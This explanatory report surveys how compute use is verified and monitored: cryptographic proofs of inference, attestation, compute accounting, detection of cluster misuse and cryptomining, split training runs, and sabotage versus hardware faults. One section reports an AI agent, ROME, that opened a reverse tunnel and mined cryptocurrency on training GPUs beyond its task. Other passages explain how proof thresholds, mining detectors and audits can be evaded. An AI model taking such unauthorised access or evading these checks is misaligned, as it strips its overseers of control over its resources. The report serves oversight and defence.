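Re-running also has a drawback for the operator, because someone has to load the operator's model weights and its customers' prompts into a cluster that the verifier also uses. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the operator to one set of weights. For each answer, it can then produce a file that is practically impossible to create unless those weights gave that answer. Anyone can check the file without seeing the weights.

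Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype of such a system, on 2 November 2026. It proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. The figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
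| GPU time compared with ordinary processing | About 72 times overall, and 94 times at the heaviest load |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Preparing the commitment | 39 minutes for about 16 million requests |

This is a large improvement on an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). But proving every request would still need dozens of GPUs for each GPU that serves users.

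Spot checks take much less computation, because a random sample of 3,200 records is usually enough to expose an operator who falsifies 0.1% of its records. At the speeds in the table, one H100 could produce 3,200 proofs in a little over eight hours, and one 24-thread processor could check them in about 15 hours. The operator must commit to its answers, for example through traffic hashes, before it learns which requests the verifier will choose.

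FlashProve can't yet check an ordinary commercial service in this way. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and it requires the model to pick tokens without randomness. It also proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while ordinary software uses floating-point numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An honest operator would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser test.

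The researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the system's protocol and a slow version of its checking software are sound. The fast version has agreed with the slow one in every test but has not been proven sound. Anthropic also warns that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. *Sable* (2026), a system for models with public weights, has weaker secrecy, and its proofs would give away a secret model after about 20,000 uses.

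*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove ordinary floating-point work instead. After the model answers, the system picks random pieces of the calculation and proves that each is correct to within a rounding tolerance. It rejected none of about 1.85 million blocks of honest matrix calculations. The prototype is still slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

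The default settings also guarantee detection only when at least half of the computation is wrong. That may be enough for a customer who suspects a company of substituting a cheaper model, but an operator could skip almost half of the declared computation on every answer and use the time for covert work. Reducing the threshold to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving by a factor of 6.6. Song also points out that a proof shows the operator has a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU did the work. A verifier would still need a separate account of chip time.

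Researchers are still exploring what they could prove about training. At a workshop in May 2026, groups from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed proving how much computation a run used, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Cankaya proposes relying on repeated computation and cross-checks for now, and switching to cryptographic proofs if they become practical.

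### Attestation and tamper-resistant hardware

A chip can also provide evidence of its own work through attestation, in which it uses a secret key to sign a statement about the firmware and software it has loaded. Attestation takes very little computing time and could cover every job, but the verifier has to trust the chip's maker and trust that the key is well protected.

Like location checks, this method is most vulnerable to an owner with physical access to the chip. A cloud customer might accept that risk because the cloud company has a reputation to protect, but a rival state might not. Shavit assumes that an owner with unlimited access can defeat the chip's protections, but expects the attack to leave damage that an inspector would notice. The firmware must also prevent the owner from reinstalling an older version that keeps no log.

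A second approach, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), would place a separate device beside an accelerator inside a tamper-resistant case. The proposed device would read the data passing between chips and look for differences from the declared work. Baker and colleagues think that some versions could be fitted to existing chips, but that the strongest would require manufacturers to redesign the surrounding hardware.

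| Method | What the verifier has to trust | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running | The cluster computes correctly | The cluster keeps models and data secret |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the checking software | Neither the proof nor its timing reveals secrets |
| Attestation | The chipmaker, the firmware and the protection of the key | The firmware has no hidden way to leak data |
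| FlexHEG | The device's maker and its tamper-resistant case | The device doesn't leak data or disrupt the chip |

A FlexHEG requires two rival states to trust the same device, a problem that the traffic gateway's optical splitters avoid. A survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, and no software update could repair a chip that the adversary had altered.

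### Company compute accounts

Governments could start with ordinary bookkeeping, which needs no new hardware. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their computing power between improving AI and other uses. A government or group of companies that wanted to slow AI development could then limit the computing power used to improve AI.

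Each company would keep a database of every job, recording its GPU-hours, GPU type, time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the database would also record the code, the datasets and any further jobs that job started. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output was used for training. Transcripts would also be available, unless a customer's contract forbids the company to keep them.

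AI systems and human reviewers would then separate the jobs that make AI more capable from those that don't, though the boundary is hard to define. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) deals with a similar difficulty in measuring the cost of developing a model, and looks for rules that companies can't easily exploit. In one of Dean and Larsen's example accounts, 64% of computing power goes to improving AI and 19% to serving customers. Another 7% is idle, including spare machines and new racks that the company hasn't switched on yet.

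The company would publish an account perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. Each account would describe about 30 projects from outside the restricted category, drawn at random in proportion to their computing power. If the company had mislabelled 10% of the computing power in that group, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. At 2%, the chance falls to 45%. Someone would also have to recognise the project as mislabelled from the company's own description of it.

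Dean and Larsen think that this basic version would fail under strong pressure to cheat. Executives might lie, staff might conspire without their knowledge, and a company might move work to computers that it doesn't report. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under such pressure. This is an estimate for a proposed system, and how much the error matters depends on the rule that the accounts have to support. If the figure means 6% of all computing power, a company with a million H100-equivalents could misreport 60,000 of them. At 40% of peak speed, these would perform about 7.6 × 10^26 operations in a year, more than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4.

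The error would also be large compared with some of the limits under discussion. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies might have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research that others can inspect. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, which is less than the margin of error in the accounts.

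## Catching unauthorised users of a cluster

Most of the methods described so far assume that the operator may be lying. If the owner is honest and someone else is using the chips, the cluster's own records become useful evidence. The unauthorised user may be an intruder, an employee, a paying customer who misstates the purpose of the work, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands) that goes beyond its task.

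### The owner's records

A cluster normally keeps several kinds of records. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, logs which GPUs each account requested and for how long. Login systems log when and from where each account signed in. Billing systems log what each project owes, and firewalls log the outside addresses that each server contacts.

An intruder who bypasses the scheduler leaves GPUs running with no matching job in the schedule. An intruder who uses a stolen password has a scheduled job, but may have logged in from an unfamiliar network. An employee who misuses the cluster is harder to catch, because the account, login and job are all genuine and only the purpose is unauthorised.

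### Comparing hours allocated with hours used

The simplest check compares the GPU-hours that the scheduler allocated with the GPU-hours that the GPUs spent working. Honest users leave a large gap between the two. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) matched second-by-second readings from 756 GPUs at an academic cluster with the scheduler's records for 31 days. In jobs of two hours or more, the GPUs were active for 61% of the allocated time, had a program loaded but did almost nothing for 15%, and had no program loaded for 24%.

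Suppose an owner with 1,000 GPUs finds the following over 30 days:

| Record | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Total available | 720,000 |
| Allocated to jobs by the scheduler | 500,000 |
| Busy, according to chip readings | 325,000 |
| Busy while allocated to a job | 305,000 |
| Busy with no job allocated | 20,000 |

Comparing the totals would not reveal the problem, because the busy hours are 65% of the allocated hours, close to the 61% in the academic cluster. The owner finds it only by matching each busy GPU with a job, hour by hour. This leaves 20,000 busy hours with no matching job, equivalent to 28 GPUs running non-stop for the month. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) puts the cloud price of an Nvidia A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, so the unmatched time would be worth $60,000 to $80,000.

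Some of the leftover hours may have innocent causes, such as maintenance tests or programs that kept running after their job ended. Lei and colleagues discarded readings that they could not reliably match to a job, which made sense for a study of energy use, but an owner looking for theft would start with those readings. Power draw can help show whether a program is loaded on a chip. In one job on an Nvidia L40S, the chip drew about 35 watts with no program loaded and about 110 watts with a program loaded but inactive. An L40S that draws 110 watts when no job is allocated to it therefore probably has a program on it that the scheduler did not start.

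The check fails if the unauthorised work runs inside an allocated job. In the example, jobs left 195,000 of their allocated hours idle, and someone with access to those jobs could use that time without creating a discrepancy in the accounts. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) reports even more unused capacity on a university cluster of 319 GPUs. Half of the cluster's jobs used less than 5% of a GPU's processing units on average, and 2.82% of reserved GPU time went to jobs that never used the GPU.

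The standard utilisation reading hides much of this slack, so Sheinberg and colleagues used a finer one that measures how many processing units are active. An owner could use it to notice a job that suddenly goes from using 5% of the units to 95%. Collecting this reading ten times a second took less than 1% of one processor core on each server.

### Recognising cryptocurrency mining

People who steal computing power often use it to mine cryptocurrency, which turns it directly into money. Mining means computing hashes repeatedly until one meets a target. Most miners join a pool, a service that divides the search among them and shares out the rewards. A mining program therefore tends to load its chip steadily, and exchanges small, regular messages with the pool.

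A steady load is weak evidence of unauthorised use on its own. *The National Research Platform* (Weitzel, Graves and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared research cluster of more than 1,400 GPUs where cryptocurrency miners got in through poorly secured web services that users had set up for running code. The staff first relied on alerts for overloaded machines, but these often flagged legitimate work, so they switched to a tool that records which commands each program runs and which project it belongs to.

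Miners can also limit their load. In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran limited miners beside ordinary web servers and databases, and the miners used about as much processor time as those programs, or less. Their detector uses the pattern of requests that programs make to the operating system. On 123 samples of real mining malware, it had an F1 score of 96% for identifying affected machines and 92% for identifying the program responsible (F1 combines the share of miners caught with the share of alerts that are correct). They designed it for ordinary cloud servers, so the scores may not carry over to GPU clusters.

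Performance counters, which record events inside a processor, are another source of evidence. Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, note that mining Bitcoin mainly loads the processor, while mining Monero, another cryptocurrency, mainly loads the memory. A detector therefore has to learn several patterns. There is little public evidence on GPUs. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) tested three configurations of one mining program on a single consumer graphics card and compared them with a design program, a graphics benchmark and a video game. None of these comparison programs resembles AI training, which, like mining, can keep a GPU busy for days.

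Traffic between GPUs might help to distinguish mining from legitimate jobs. Sheinberg and colleagues found regular bursts of this traffic in the multi-GPU jobs they examined. GPUs used for mining can search separately and have little data to exchange, so a job that keeps eight GPUs fully busy with almost no traffic between them would be worth checking. This wouldn't help with the 95% of jobs on that cluster that asked for only one GPU.

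### A test on campus traffic

Contact with a mining pool is a more specific sign. Owners can block known pool addresses, but pools change their addresses and most now offer encryption. In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a detector that needs only the addresses, sizes and timing of packets. More than half of the mining packets in their data were 105 to 110 bytes long, compared with less than a tenth of ordinary packets.

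The detector first uses a classifier to examine ten packets at a time and flag suspicious connections. It then sends the outside address the greeting a miner would send and checks for a mining pool's standard reply.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on six hours of traffic from a campus network, with 28,074 encrypted connections, 150 of which were cryptocurrency mining. On its more sensitive setting, the classifier caught 132 of the 150, or 88%, compared with 99% on the data used to develop it. It also wrongly flagged 3.85% of the other connections, or about 1,075, so roughly eight in nine alerts were false. The second stage removed all of the false alarms but couldn't recover the 18 mining connections the classifier had missed.

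In a separate test, 147 of 149 known pool addresses replied to the greeting. The other two probably required a registered key. A pool that replies only to clients with such a key would therefore be dismissed as a false alarm. The legitimate campus traffic consisted of web browsing, video and downloads. Servers in a GPU cluster, however, send each other many automatic messages, so the false-alarm rate there could be quite different.

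Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, found no public dataset of cryptocurrency mining in cloud data centres, so they tested six common types of classifier on two collections of other network attacks. Their results are therefore mainly a warning about how researchers measure accuracy. On the first collection, five of the six classifiers caught 97% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of normal events. Because only about 3% of events were attacks, about 57% of the alerts were false. These five classifiers were right about 96% of the time, slightly less often than a classifier that never raised an alarm would have been (97%).

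One classifier scored 99.996% before Chakravorty and Elsayed removed information such as the time of each event. The attacks happened in blocks, so the time alone was almost enough to identify them. On the second collection, accuracy fell from above 99.5% to between 77 and 80% when the test included types of attack that were not in the training data.

### Two campaigns in 2025

On 2 November 2025, attackers began mining cryptocurrency on the accounts of several customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, they used stolen login credentials with almost full administrator rights and had miners running within ten minutes of gaining access. They set up 14 groups of machines, each starting at 20 and able to grow to 999. They restricted some groups to machines with GPUs or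 other AI chips.

AWS's monitoring service detected logins from an unusual network and location, requests unusual for the accounts, and connections to known mining addresses. An owner who relied on the monthly bill might have found out weeks later. AWS, which sells the service, does not give its detection or false-alarm rate.

The second campaign exploited Ray, an open-source program that distributes AI jobs across a cluster. Its control panel accepts jobs without a password because the developers expect owners to keep it on a closed network, but many owners don't. Lumelsky and Elbaz, who work for the security company Oligo, counted more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, though only some were compromised and some were decoys. They found attackers using exposed clusters for mining in November 2025 and think the campaign may have begun in September 2024.

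The attackers used only about 60% of a cluster's processors, which would not trigger an alarm set for full load. On one cluster of A100s, programs occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's control panel showed 0% GPU use. Lumelsky and Elbaz interpret this as a hidden miner. A program that is loaded but idle would produce the same readings, and Lei and colleagues found that legitimate jobs are often in this state. The chip's own activity and power readings could distinguish the two. The attackers' commands were also visible in Ray's job history, so an owner who read it could have found them without a special detector.

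### An agent that mined during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a research team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reports a case with no human intruder. The team was training a model called ROME to carry out programming tasks. During reinforcement learning, the model ran commands in what was supposed to be a closed environment.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured firewall, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

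The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with the training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code, and the model's logs contained the commands that had started the traffic. In one case the agent had opened a reverse tunnel, an outgoing connection through which an outside computer can send commands back in. It had also mined cryptocurrency on GPUs assigned to training. Neither action was in the task instructions or needed to complete the tasks.

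According to the team, the behaviour happened during training, and the firewall revealed it before the usual measures of training progress did. The firewall was also a better source of warning because it was separate from the environment where the agent ran commands. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reported instead that the behaviour "wasn't seen in the training stage".

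The matching times and logged commands are strong evidence that the agent started the activity, but the evidence about why is weaker. The team calls the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, but doesn't report an experiment that isolates the cause. Its description of the incident gives no figures for the GPU time lost, the number of episodes or any money earned, so the scale of the mining is unknown.

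### Splitting a run between cloud providers

A cloud company knows who pays for its chips and for how long, but usually can't see a customer's code or data. A customer might therefore describe a training run as something else. The telemetry classifiers of 2026 could expose this. But Rahman and Tajdari expect cloud companies to set a high alarm threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers, which would also let more disguised training through.

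A customer can also divide a training run between several companies so that each part stays below a legal limit. Researchers call this "structuring", after the practice of splitting bank payments to avoid reporting rules. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that structuring is becoming easier as new training methods need less communication between clusters.

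From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Suppose a similar rule required cloud companies to report such runs, and a customer split one across seven companies, renting 5,000 H100s from each for 90 days. At 40% of peak speed, each company would see about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, less than a sixth of the threshold, even though the whole run would total 1.1 × 10^26.

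If all seven clusters belonged to one company, it could add up the hours from its own records, which Heim, Fist and colleagues consider relatively straightforward in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). The company would still have to recognise one customer behind several accounts, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would require it to do so. Seven separate companies would have to share at least the customer's true owner, the type and number of chips, the dates, and whether the work looked like training. Without the owner's identity, subsidiaries with different names would look like separate customers.

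Providers would also have to share this information about customers whose use is well below the legal limit. If a customer might split a run equally between up to ten providers, each provider would need to report any customer that uses at least 10^25 operations, or about 10,000 H100s for a month. Few customers rent that much. To catch a run split between a hundred providers, the reporting threshold would have to be 10^24 operations, or about 1,000 H100s for a month, which would expose the business of many more customers.

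A high total doesn't prove there was a single run, because a large company might have seven unrelated projects. The providers would need further evidence, such as regular data transfers between the seven sites. Heim and colleagues also point out that customer information is commercially sensitive, and that competitors who share it may break antitrust law. They call for a way to exchange it that protects privacy. A neutral body could add up the figures and contact the providers only when a customer's total passes the limit.

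Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are optimistic that cloud companies could detect split training runs. Rahman and Tajdari note that this depends on each company reliably recognising training on its own chips. It also depends on participation, since the total would omit any chips that the customer owns or rents from a company outside the scheme.

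### From an account to a person or a state

Logs can show which account did something, when, and from which network address, but not who was using the account. In the AWS campaign, the accounts belonged to the victims. An employee whose account ran a miner could claim that someone stole the password. To test that claim, the cluster's owner needs evidence tied more closely to the person, such as use of a physical login key, or mining income paid to a wallet that the employee controls.

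Even a confirmed cryptocurrency miner may have permission to use the cluster that way. Shi and colleagues say their system can't distinguish researchers who study mining from people who mine for profit. They suggest checking how long the mining lasted and how many machines in the same place used the same mining pool. The cluster's owner can also ask the researcher's supervisor, which a treaty inspector may not be able to do.

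In the Ray campaign there was often no account to trace, because the control panel did not require a login. Lumelsky and Elbaz had the name "IronErn440" from a code-sharing site, the addresses of rented servers, and a wallet for Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom. When the code-sharing site removed their account, the attackers moved to another site within days. Several groups were also competing for the same clusters and shutting down each other's miners, so evidence from one machine could come from more than one group.

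Connecting an attack to a state is harder still. The Ray malware checked whether a victim was in China and, if so, downloaded its files from servers reachable there. This suggests that the attackers expected victims in China, but not that the attackers themselves were Chinese or worked for a government. A criminal group and an intelligence service could rent the same servers and use the same tools. To tell them apart, investigators would need evidence from outside the cluster, such as payment records for the servers or testimony from someone involved.

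The same problem arises with paying customers. A cloud company can check the registration of the firm that signs the contract, but the firm may be acting for someone else, as the front companies that allegedly bought chips for Huawei did.

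## Telling sabotage of computation from ordinary faults

An intruder may want to damage the work on a cluster instead of stealing computing time. How easily such sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault depends partly on how often clusters break down on their own.

### How often large clusters fail

Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Hardware failures caused 78% of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on unreliable network links.

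*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs was interrupted 2.3 times a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs in each server, that is about nine interruptions a day, or one every 2.6 hours. The rate for Llama 3 was 3.8 per 1,000 servers, so individual servers have become more reliable, but the larger job still stops slightly more often. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to ten minutes, so if every failure required a full restart, the job would spend only 44% of its time training.

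They also list what interrupted the 32,000-GPU job:

| Recorded cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices attached to the server's internal data links | 122 | 18.0% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Invalid or silently wrong numbers | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Unknown | 7 | 1.0% |
| All other causes | 273 | 40.3% |

This job normally has about 64 interruptions a week, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about eight. If a saboteur added one interruption a week, it would take about five years to detect the increase from the total.

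The breakdown by cause is more useful. At nine interruptions a day, the table covers about 74 days, so unexplained interruptions happened less than once a week. One extra unexplained interruption a week would be noticeable within months. Attacks that looked like memory failures would be much harder to notice, because the job had about 15 of those a week.

Repair records don't reliably show which machines were defective. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, notes that operators remove machines for confirmed faults, for poor performance and sometimes as a precaution. Slowdowns from congested links are also ambiguous. They last 72 minutes on average, according to evidence cited in *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for clusters.

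Engineers are good at finding where a fault is. Salpekar and colleagues tested their diagnostic tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures. It identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the rest. But the tool finds the server that is holding up the job, not the cause, so its result would be the same whether the server was worn out or somebody had tampered with it.

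### Wrong results without an error

In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, so a training run continues with bad numbers. The owner is therefore less likely to notice it than a crash. Possible causes include manufacturing defects, ageing circuits and cosmic rays.

A faulty GPU can make large errors. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated one multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10^20, but the chip occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

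The Chinese technology company ByteDance monitored training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents involving 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Google estimated a similar rate for training its Gemini models, one every week or two, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible training failure. The rate fell as engineers removed bad chips, from 13 incidents in the first half of the period to five in the second.

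*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. About a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the chips went into service, and 40% appeared after roughly a year of use. Temperatures, clock speeds and the chips' own error counts looked normal. Some faults corrupted a calculation and the program crashed later, at a correct line of code. Engineers therefore suspected the software and sometimes spent weeks looking for a bug.

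Training loss, the usual measure of a model's errors as it learns, is a poor warning sign, so a normal loss curve is weak evidence that nobody has interfered with a run. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted calculations in two small language models. The largest initial changes in loss tended to fade, while the corruptions with the largest lasting effect barely changed the loss when they happened. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared healthy machines with faulty ones that a cloud company had withdrawn from service. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of that work, a model's weights can drift badly while its loss looks normal.

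### Checking the arithmetic

The simplest check is to do a calculation twice and compare the results. Repeating everything would double the amount of computing, so engineers repeat selected parts or use checksums, which are sums that should agree if the calculation is right.

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The check uses the rule

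C × 1 = A × (B × 1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so that multiplying by it adds up each row.

1. Add up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15.
2. Multiply A by these sums, which gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
3. Add up the rows of C, which gives 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93.

The sums match. If the chip had returned 23 instead of 22, the first row of C would add up to 42, and the mismatch would reveal the error. Two errors in the same row can cancel out, for example if the chip returned 20 and 21 instead of 19 and 22. A similar check on the columns would catch this. Together, the row and column checks can also locate a single wrong number, which is where the failed row and column cross.

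Adding up the rows of large matrices takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a simple checksum built into the multiplication added no measurable overhead but missed some errors. A more thorough check took three times as long as the multiplication for matrices with 1,024 rows, but only 11% as long for matrices with 65,536. Once the check had found an error, repeating the multiplication was always faster than working out how to repair the result.

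AI chips usually work with low-precision numbers, so rounding keeps checksums from matching exactly even when the computation is correct. This makes the checksums less sensitive to errors. Lei and colleagues reduced the problem by calculating the sums from the more precise values that the chip holds before its final rounding. They then detected nearly all artificial errors that were about as large as the typical remaining rounding difference. With low-precision sums, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected about as reliably.

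The Aegis system treats a mismatch only as grounds for suspicion. It repeats the suspect calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the two results bit by bit. It also compares results that the training software already calculates twice to save memory. In production, Aegis slowed training by 0.86%. Engineers later found one faulty GPU that it had missed, where the fault affected a part of the model Aegis did not cover.

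A confirmed mismatch does not prove that the hardware is faulty. One of the alarms at ByteDance came from a bug in the training software, which had written data to the wrong place in memory. Checksums also have a blind spot. If somebody alters an input, such as matrix A, before the multiplication starts, the checksum will not detect the change, because both sides of the check will use the altered numbers.

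### Comparing machines and replaying a run

Large training jobs run several copies of the model on different groups of GPUs, so engineers can compare the copies to find faults. When something looks wrong, Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, replays the run from a saved checkpoint. It splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares hashes of the values that pass between parts of the model. If the hashes differ, the system looks for the group that doesn't match the others and removes it, so that training can resume, usually within an hour. It then replays the faulty step in more detail to find the GPU responsible.

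The method requires healthy machines to produce identical results, so the software has to perform additions in the same order every time. At ByteDance, this changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%.

| Check | Detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss and the size of weight corrections | 25% of defective GPUs | Almost none |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% in Zheng and colleagues' test, 2 of 8 machines in Lei and colleagues' | Often hours per GPU |
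| Checksums and repeated calculations (Aegis) | 8 of 8 machines | 0.86% slower in production |
| Replay and comparison (SDCHunter) | All known defective GPUs, 91% of artificial faults | Under 4% slower during replay |

The perfect score for replay is weak evidence that it catches every faulty GPU, because the sample probably left out those that SDCHunter missed. The percentages for the other methods fit a sample of 40 GPUs, the same number that SDCHunter had found. The 91% for artificial faults is a better guide to how well replay detects faults.

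A more serious limit is that comparing machines can't detect an error that they all make. Zheng and colleagues consider such an error unlikely because hardware defects are rare and independent. But a saboteur could cause one by changing the software on every machine.

Repeating a step on the same machines has a similar weakness. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) found that recomputing the latest training step effectively limited the damage from intermittent faults. Recomputing would not help against altered software, which would make the same error again. An owner who suspects sabotage therefore needs to check the result on machines the attacker could not have reached, such as a small isolated cluster with software installed from a separately stored copy. A trusted cluster for treaty checks could serve the same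 purpose.

### Signs of deliberate interference

Hardware faults tend to recur on the same few machines. The 37 interruptions from wrong numbers in Meta's job came from seven servers, and every incident that Aegis found at ByteDance was reproducible on the same GPU. Sabotage through software, a supplier or a stolen account is more likely to cause failures on otherwise unrelated machines that share a software version, a delivery batch, an administrator or a time of day.

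Suppose ten servers fail and all ten run a firmware version that is on 20% of the fleet. If the version had nothing to do with the failures, the chance of this would be 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. That is strong evidence of a common cause, but the cause may not be sabotage. Salpekar and colleagues traced a rise in storage failures to a firmware bug that stopped the drives from saving data. A bad production batch could also cause a cluster of failures in one supplier's hardware.

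Investigators can also mistake coincidences for meaningful patterns if they compare many characteristics. If they compare the failed machines on 100 characteristics and flag any match that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, they should expect about one false match. A pattern is more convincing if it correctly predicts which machines will fail next.

Swapping components can narrow down the cause. If the fault recurs when engineers move a GPU to another server, the GPU is probably responsible. If it disappears when they reinstall an older version of the software, they should compare the two versions line by line. But they have to wait long enough to be sure the fault is gone. One of ByteDance's faulty GPUs passed every test after a restart and failed again a month later. Zheng and colleagues also found that detailed monitoring made some faults less frequent, so investigating a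 fault can make it harder to observe.

The strongest evidence of intent is code that does harm only under conditions someone must have chosen. The best-documented example is fast16, malware from 2005 that altered calculation programs as they ran. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes how it was meant to spread through a facility so that every computer would give equivalent wrong answers. Repeating a calculation on a second machine there would have produced the same error.

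Symantec's analysis, *Fast16*, found that the malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives in two engineering packages, and only when the simulated material was denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium reaches that density only under the compression of a nuclear implosion. Errors from a worn-out chip would not be limited to such specific conditions. The attackers had also adapted the code to as many as ten versions of the target software.

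Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, had a similar purpose but attacked machinery. It was built to destroy centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, according to The Hacker News (2026). It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, so the damage looked like mechanical failure. Here too, the code proved the sabotage, because a sabotaged centrifuge looks much like one that failed on its own.

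Code can show what an attacker intended but leave the attacker's identity uncertain. The security expert Bruce Schneier says fast16 is almost certainly the work of a state and probably American (Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*). Even that much took two decades to become public.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Physical attacks are much easier to recognise as sabotage. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes destroyed equipment and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage, according to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* (2026). In September AWS said it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites.

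Iran's Revolutionary Guard soon claimed the attacks and said that the data centres supported enemy intelligence work, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* (2026). The claim settles who was responsible, but the stated military use of the sites is only the attacker's account.

Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres that autumn. On 23 September, a Russian strike damaged a site in Kyiv and disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households. Between 8 and 18 October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, one belonging to the social media company VK, and one that the bank Sberbank was building, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026).

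Yandex confirmed that its sites in Sasovo and Vladimir had stopped working and that several sections of its 63 MW site in Kaluga were out of service. The drone maker Fire Point announced that its drones had hit the Kaluga site, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *FP-1 drones strike Yandex' largest data center* (2026). Fire Point had a commercial reason to advertise the strike, but Yandex's confirmation of damage there supports the claim. A senior official told Politico anonymously that Ukraine wanted to show it could retaliate in kind, according to a Romanian summary, Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*.

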